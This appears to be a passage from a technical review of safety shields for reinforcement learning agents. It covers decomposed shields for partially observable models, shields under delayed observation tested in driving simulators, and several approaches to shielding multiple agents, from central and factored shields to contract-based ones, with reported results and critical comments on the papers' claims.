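The time limit was 100,000 seconds (more than a day), so local shields were at least 62 times faster on Obstacle(20) and at least 116 times faster on Refuel(16,18). Dividing the model saved no time on the smallest problem.

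Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu write that their method works in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other approaches can handle. Their results do not support this if size means the number of states. The largest model for which they could compute a single shield had 10,368 states. The largest model with a stated size that they could handle in parts had 49,235, less than five times as many. They also solved a 16×16 version of *Evade* whose full model was too large to build. Even if the number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, because both robots can be anywhere, extrapolating from the 10×10 version gives about 107,000 states, or about ten times as many as in the 10,368-state model. The claim might hold for the number of belief supports, but they do not report that number.

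Agents with local shields committed no violations. The figures for unshielded agents are again 3,153 and 1,023, although this study used only four of the six worlds, so the authors seem to have copied them from the earlier paper.

A more serious problem is that the lists may have no action in common. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no allowed action leads to a bad state, but not that an allowed action always remains. Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells in different quadrants, and only a move east is safe in one and only a move west in the other. Each local shield checks only the cell in its own quadrant, where a safe move exists, so neither intervenes earlier, even though together they allow no action.

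A single shield for the whole model would classify this pair of cells as lost and block the action that led to it. Junges and colleagues prove that two safe belief supports are also safe together if the same policy wins from both, but no such policy exists here. The 2025 paper does not specify what the agent should do in this case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback such as braking or landing when a system has left its winning region, but a fallback carries no guarantee.

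The experiments show roughly how dividing a shield affects performance. During training, agents with local shields succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both succeeded in 95%. If the lists had often been empty, the final success rate would probably have been lower.

### Allowing for late signals

Even with a clear view of the road, a car can act on old information because its sensors and computers need time to collect and process data. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) adapted the classical shield to this delay in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. The group included Bloem and Bettina Könighofer in Graz and Martin Fränzle of the University of Oldenburg, who had already worked with others on safety games with delays.

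If signals arrive δ steps late, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the actions the agent has chosen since. It must account for every state that could have resulted, and it allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, in the group's model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction every half second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian could be up to 3 metres from the observed position.

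The algorithm, which comes from Fränzle's earlier work, first solves the game without a delay and then increases the delay one step at a time. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the algorithm can remove it before the next round. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

The shield has to remember the agent's recent actions because they help determine where the agent is now. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba calculates that if the delay is δ steps and the shield remembers only the last μ actions, a state can be safe only if it is at least δ − μ + 1 steps from leaving the winning region. With a delay of three steps, this minimum is one step if the shield remembers all three actions and four steps if it remembers none.

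When a post-shield has to replace an action, it may have several safe alternatives. The group tried two scores for choosing among them. Robustness is a state's distance from danger, measured in steps, and controllability is the longest delay under which the state would stay safe. The shield picks the action with the best average score over all the states the agent could be in. The thesis proves that the two scores can differ by any amount, but in the tests they usually led to the same action. The group used robustness for the driving tests because it takes less computation.

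### Driving tests

Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe their work as the first use of shields in a realistic driving simulator. They made the standard automatic driver in CARLA, an open-source simulator, more reckless and then shielded it. Because this driver was not a learning agent, the experiment tested the shield as a safety device but not its effect on learning.

In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, up to 20. This gave about 1.1 million combinations. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast. The group deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. In their model, a car at top speed needed 100 metres to stop.

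Without a delay, the shield made the car brake continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and switched on and off several times, because it guarded against dangerous moves that the other car did not make. In the other scenario, pedestrians stood near a crossing, and the car was not allowed to exceed 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crossing than the car. Here too, longer delays led to earlier braking. The group varied the starting positions and speeds of the cars and recorded no collisions, but did not report the number of runs.

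They measured how much caution reduced performance in a separate grid world, where a robot collected treasures for 2,000 steps while avoiding a child who chased it. The table combines these results, averaged over 100 runs, with the time needed to compute the driving shields. One step of delay in the driving tests is half a second. The pre-shield results and the first computation time come from the thesis.

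| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for two cars (seconds) | 1.5 | 13 | 48 | 167 |
| Computation for pedestrians (seconds) | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |
| Treasures with a pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures with a post-shield (robustness) | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the same post-shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

A three-step delay reduced the number of treasures by almost 40% with either kind of shield. More than half of that loss came with the first step of delay, so even a small reduction could be valuable if it eliminated the delay.

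The driving model also rounded positions and speeds, so the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no allowed action. No violation followed, but the guarantee did not cover those moments. As with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's behaviour is undefined when the real world differs from the model. Cano Córdoba concludes in the thesis that the method is not ready for use in today's technology. He adds that a shield that always prepares for the worst case may brake so often that users lose trust in it.

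His thesis also describes a probabilistic shield that he developed for a self-parking car in FOCETA, a European research project. This car did have a learning agent, which operated the pedals and steering wheel to follow a planned route. The shield was meant to protect pedestrians while intervening more gently than an automatic emergency brake that considers only the time to a collision.

Building the model took most of the work. Cano Córdoba derived the car's behaviour from a detailed simulation of a real vehicle, which he could run but not inspect. He gave adult, child and elderly pedestrians different walking speeds, and tested the system in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator.

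To keep the model small, Cano Córdoba used a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and allowed only the commands that every shield permitted. If the car can avoid one pedestrian only by accelerating and another only by braking, no command is left and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The local shields of Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu have the same problem, but Cano Córdoba states it openly. He did not encounter such a case in his tests, since hard braking is usually safe at the low speeds of a car park. Braking would be less reliable on a faster road, where a car needs much longer to stop.

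## Shields for several learning agents at once

When several agents share an environment, whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do at the same time. A robot can safely enter a free cell unless another robot enters it in the same step. A shield therefore has to check joint actions, which consist of one action from each agent, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. The number of joint states also grows exponentially. On a grid with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 combinations of positions and four have 100 million.

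It can also be unclear which agent to correct. If two robots are about to collide, stopping either one may be enough, and the safety rule does not specify which should stop.

### Choosing which agent to correct

Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Topcu took up this choice with Suda Bharadwaj, who worked in Austin, and Rayna Dimitrova of the University of Leicester. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj et al., 2019) assigns a cost to interference and computes a shield that enforces the safety rule at the lowest cost. In her 2019 slides, Könighofer lists two ways to set the cost. One counts the interferences, and the other sets a different cost for each agent, so that a warehouse could, for example, protect its most urgent deliveries. The group also developed fair shields, which avoid correcting the same agent repeatedly. They tested the method on simulated drones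 in a warehouse.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling describe an early paper on multi-agent enforcement, apparently this one, as very restricted. Its environment is deterministic, and its specification already defines which actions are valid. Such a shield can override a forbidden action, but it does not compute the possible consequences of an allowed one.

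### One shield for everyone, or one for each area

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applied shielding to agents that learn together. Its co-authors Ehlers and Topcu had also co-written the first paper on shields for RL, and Bharadwaj had worked with Bloem on minimum-cost shields. The other authors, Ingy ElSayed-Aly and Lu Feng of the University of Virginia and Christopher Amato of Northeastern University, were new to shielding research.

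Their central shield comes from solving a safety game in which all the agents together form one player. In the example, a blue robot is in cell 3 of a six-cell corridor and an orange robot is in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision: (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left), with blue's action first. If the robots choose (stay, left), the shield replaces it with (stay, stay) and gives the orange robot a penalty of 1.

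The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, but more than one correction can meet this rule. In the example, (left, left) would also be safe and change only one action, blue's. If the robots choose (right, left), stopping both would change two actions, so the shield would make one of them retreat instead. The rule resembles the counting cost of 2019 but includes no fairness requirement, so the shield could make the same robot give way every time.

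The convergence proof of Alshiekh and colleagues does not apply to several agents, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to assess convergence.

To limit the exponential growth, they also divide the map among factored shields, each of which monitors one area and the agents in it. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. The orange robot can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield lets it leave and the first lets it enter. If the blue robot stays in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request and the orange robot stays in cell 4. Because requests can be rejected, the second shield keeps other robots out of cell 4 until the orange one has left.

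This scheme needs a default action that is always safe. A robot on a grid can stay where it is, but a car at speed may have no such action. The designers also have to choose the areas by hand. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save little computation if many agents interact.

The experiments covered six problems. In four, two robots moved on a grid map and learned with CQ-learning, which lets agents act independently except where they detect conflicts. In the other two, four agents moved in an open space and learned with MADDPG, which uses neural networks and trains each agent with models of the others' behaviour. Each shield took less than two minutes to compute, but on the grid maps the group could not compute a central shield for more than two robots.

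The table shows the results on the grid maps after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. A robot earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 30 for hitting the other robot. The robots did not collide when either type of shield was used.

| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
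| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield increased the reward on three maps and reduced it by about half a point on Pentagon. Factored shields reduced the reward on Pentagon and SUNY, possibly because agents lose time when they switch shields. The gain on MIT was large partly because CQ-learning did so badly there without a shield. Independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm in which the agents ignore each other, achieved a reward of 77.3 on that map with no shield and no collisions.

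On other maps, independent Q-learning caused many collisions, and a larger collision penalty did not reliably prevent them. On the MIT and SUNY maps, high penalties made the robots stop pursuing their targets.

In the open spaces, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times during 20,000 training episodes on *Cross* and about 14,419 times on *Antipodal*. With factored shields, they never collided. Rewards were similar on *Cross*, but the shields lowered them on *Antipodal*. The abstract's claim that shielding does not compromise the quality of learned policies is therefore too strong, although most users would accept some loss of reward to avoid 14,000 collisions.

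Wenli Xiao, Yiwei Lyu and John Dolan later made the division flexible. The review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* describes how their dynamic shields merge when agents come close and would otherwise block each other, and split again when the agents move apart. These shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely, as Brorholt and colleagues point out.

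### Splitting the central shield

A central shield has to receive every agent's choice before any agent acts, which requires fast and reliable communication. Könighofer's slides from April 2019 list distributed shields as future work. In October of that year, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues in Topcu's group proposed computing the corrections on board each agent while the system runs. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), they argued that earlier methods had to consider every possible behaviour in advance and required each agent to know the state of all the others.

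Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, eliminated the agents' need to communicate while they run. Nobody from Graz took part, but Amato had worked with Ehlers and Topcu on the 2021 paper, ElSayed-Aly helped the team with shield synthesis, and the team used a synthesis tool that Ehlers had co-written.

One method computes a central shield and then splits it into one shield per agent. The algorithm starts with a single safe joint action and tries to add more actions for each agent in turn. It accepts an action only if every combination with the other agents' accepted actions is safe.

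In the corridor, the algorithm could start with (stay, stay). It can add left for the blue robot but not right. It can then add right for the orange robot but not left, because the blue one might stay. The resulting shields allow four of the six safe joint actions. They exclude (left, left) and (right, right), in which one robot's move is safe only if the other robot moves too. If the algorithm starts with (left, left) instead, the orange robot can do anything, but the blue robot has to move left.

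Each agent's shield also has to determine which state the central shield would be in. It may be unable to do so if that state depends on an action it can't observe, such as another agent closing a valve. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would leave the next state ambiguous.

In the grid tests, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The restrictions apply mainly when the robots are close together, where coordination matters most, so the averages understate the loss. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither type of shield consistently performs better. With random starting positions, however, separate shields lowered the reward from 88.4 to 80.3 on Pentagon and from 78.1 to 73.1 on SUNY. Both differences are more than twice their standard error.

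The results were better in a test with two particles that had momentum but could not observe their speed. The shields inferred the speed from successive positions and prevented every violation. With random starts, agents scored 80.5 with separate shields, 70.8 with a central shield and 33.2 with no shield.

The method still requires computing a central shield. For two robots on a grid, that shield had 71,130 states before the team removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the count tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. All agents must also receive the same safety-relevant information. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their environment models contained "subtle but serious bugs", which could have invalidated the guarantee.

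### When each agent observes something different

In many settings, each agent receives its own observation and cannot share it. The standard model for this is the decentralised POMDP. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) extended their method to such settings in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

One method for shielding several agents starts with a set of safe actions for each agent in every state. An agent that cannot tell several states apart may then take only the actions that are in its sets for all of those states. If the sets are poorly chosen, the agent may have no allowed actions left.

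Melcer and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose different ones. Only the first agent can tell the states apart. Both stay safe if the second agent always plays *a* and the first adapts to the state. Fixing the first agent's action instead would require the second to adapt to a state it cannot identify. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, so they use a satisfiability solver to search for a suitable one.

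No algorithm can solve this problem in every case. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists. According to the project poster by Tripakis and Amato (2024), *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, letting the agents remember a limited number of past observations helps but lengthens the computation.

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same team, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, trains a shield without a given model or safety specification, but still assumes that every agent can observe the full state. The poster describes ongoing work of this kind as suitable for training environments that tolerate some violations, so this approach does not guarantee safety from the first step.

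*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is by Yang and Yoshida, two Oxford researchers who had not taken part in the earlier work on shields. In their method, the designer writes a protocol that specifies which states may come next, and a program translates it into a shield for each agent. Each shield tracks the states the system could be in, much as belief supports do for a single agent. Even two blind robots can pass each other safely this way if they follow a fixed sequence of moves.

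Yang and Yoshida tested robots that chose at random among the allowed actions. On a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded robots collided in 73% of runs. With the most permissive shield and a view of two cells in each direction, they never collided and reached their targets in 93% of runs. Blind robots also avoided collisions, but they reached their targets in only 30% of runs, and in 33% the shield allowed no action. A more cautious protocol avoided such failures by often keeping the robots in place, so they reached their targets in about 5% of runs.

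### Promises between agents

Asger Horn Brorholt, Kim Larsen and Christian Schilling, at Aalborg University in Denmark, avoid computing a central shield. Larsen had already written a paper about shields for timed systems with Bloem and Könighofer in 2020, which Brorholt and Schilling did not co-write.

Their example is a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and an agent in each of the others brakes, coasts or accelerates. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Only the rearmost car can have its own shield that keeps the gap in front of it within these limits. Any other car, even in a safe position, could be rammed from behind and brought to a standstill, and it could then no longer control the gap ahead.

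Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem. The notation ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ means that component *C* guarantees *G* as long as assumption *A* holds. The rearmost car needs no assumption, and its shield guarantees that it will not hit car 2. The shield of car 2 assumes this and guarantees that car 2 will not hit car 3, and so on along the line. The standard form of the argument is a chain:

⟨true⟩ *C*₁ ⟨*G*₁⟩, ⟨*G*₁⟩ *C*₂ ⟨*G*₂⟩, …, ⟨*G*ₙ₋₁⟩ *C*ₙ ⟨*φ*⟩.

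If every link holds, the whole system satisfies the safety rule *φ*. Each shield needs only the speeds of two cars and the gap between them. In the case studies, this reduced the computation from hours to seconds, and the cars do not have to communicate on the road. However, someone has to supply the guarantees, and the assumptions must not be circular, so the method does not cover two robots that each depend on the other to give way.

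*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), allows such circles. They seem to be connected to Bloem's group only through the literature, since they adapt the safety games of Alshiekh and colleagues.

In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The team earns most from (1,0), which a central shield would allow. But if each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither can choose 1, and only (0,0) remains. If the second agent commits to choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1, which makes (1,0) available again.

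This is the strictest way to separate the shields. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm would keep two of the three safe joint actions, but whether (1,0) was one of them would depend on an arbitrary starting point and order. With Adalat and colleagues' contracts, this choice depends on the reward.

A contract contains one promise per agent, and together the promises must imply the safety rule. To check a contract, the algorithm starts with all the joint states and removes those in which an agent has broken its promise. It then repeatedly removes states where the agents cannot each be given a list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a remaining state. If the initial state remains, the promises can safely depend on each other because the algorithm has checked them together. During training, another algorithm tries out the approved contracts, switching only between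 episodes, and increasingly uses those that bring the team the most reward.

In one test, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back, so its shield lets it through the doorways only if a contract commits the other two to staying on their plates.

Adalat and colleagues tested six environments, with three runs for each setting. In three of the environments, separate shields without promises could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, contracts increased the reward and brought it closer to that of a shielded team under central control.

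The search for contracts can be long. For a line of cars, it went through 12,001 candidates and approved 22. The agents can reach the best safe behaviour only if one of the approved contracts allows it, and they have to agree on the active contract during training. Designers also supply much of the knowledge about coordination, because they write the statements used to build the promises, such as "this agent has not abandoned its plate". The tests had only two or three learning agents. The check still covers the joint states of all of them, so contracts do not remove the exponential growth that Brorholt and colleagues avoid.
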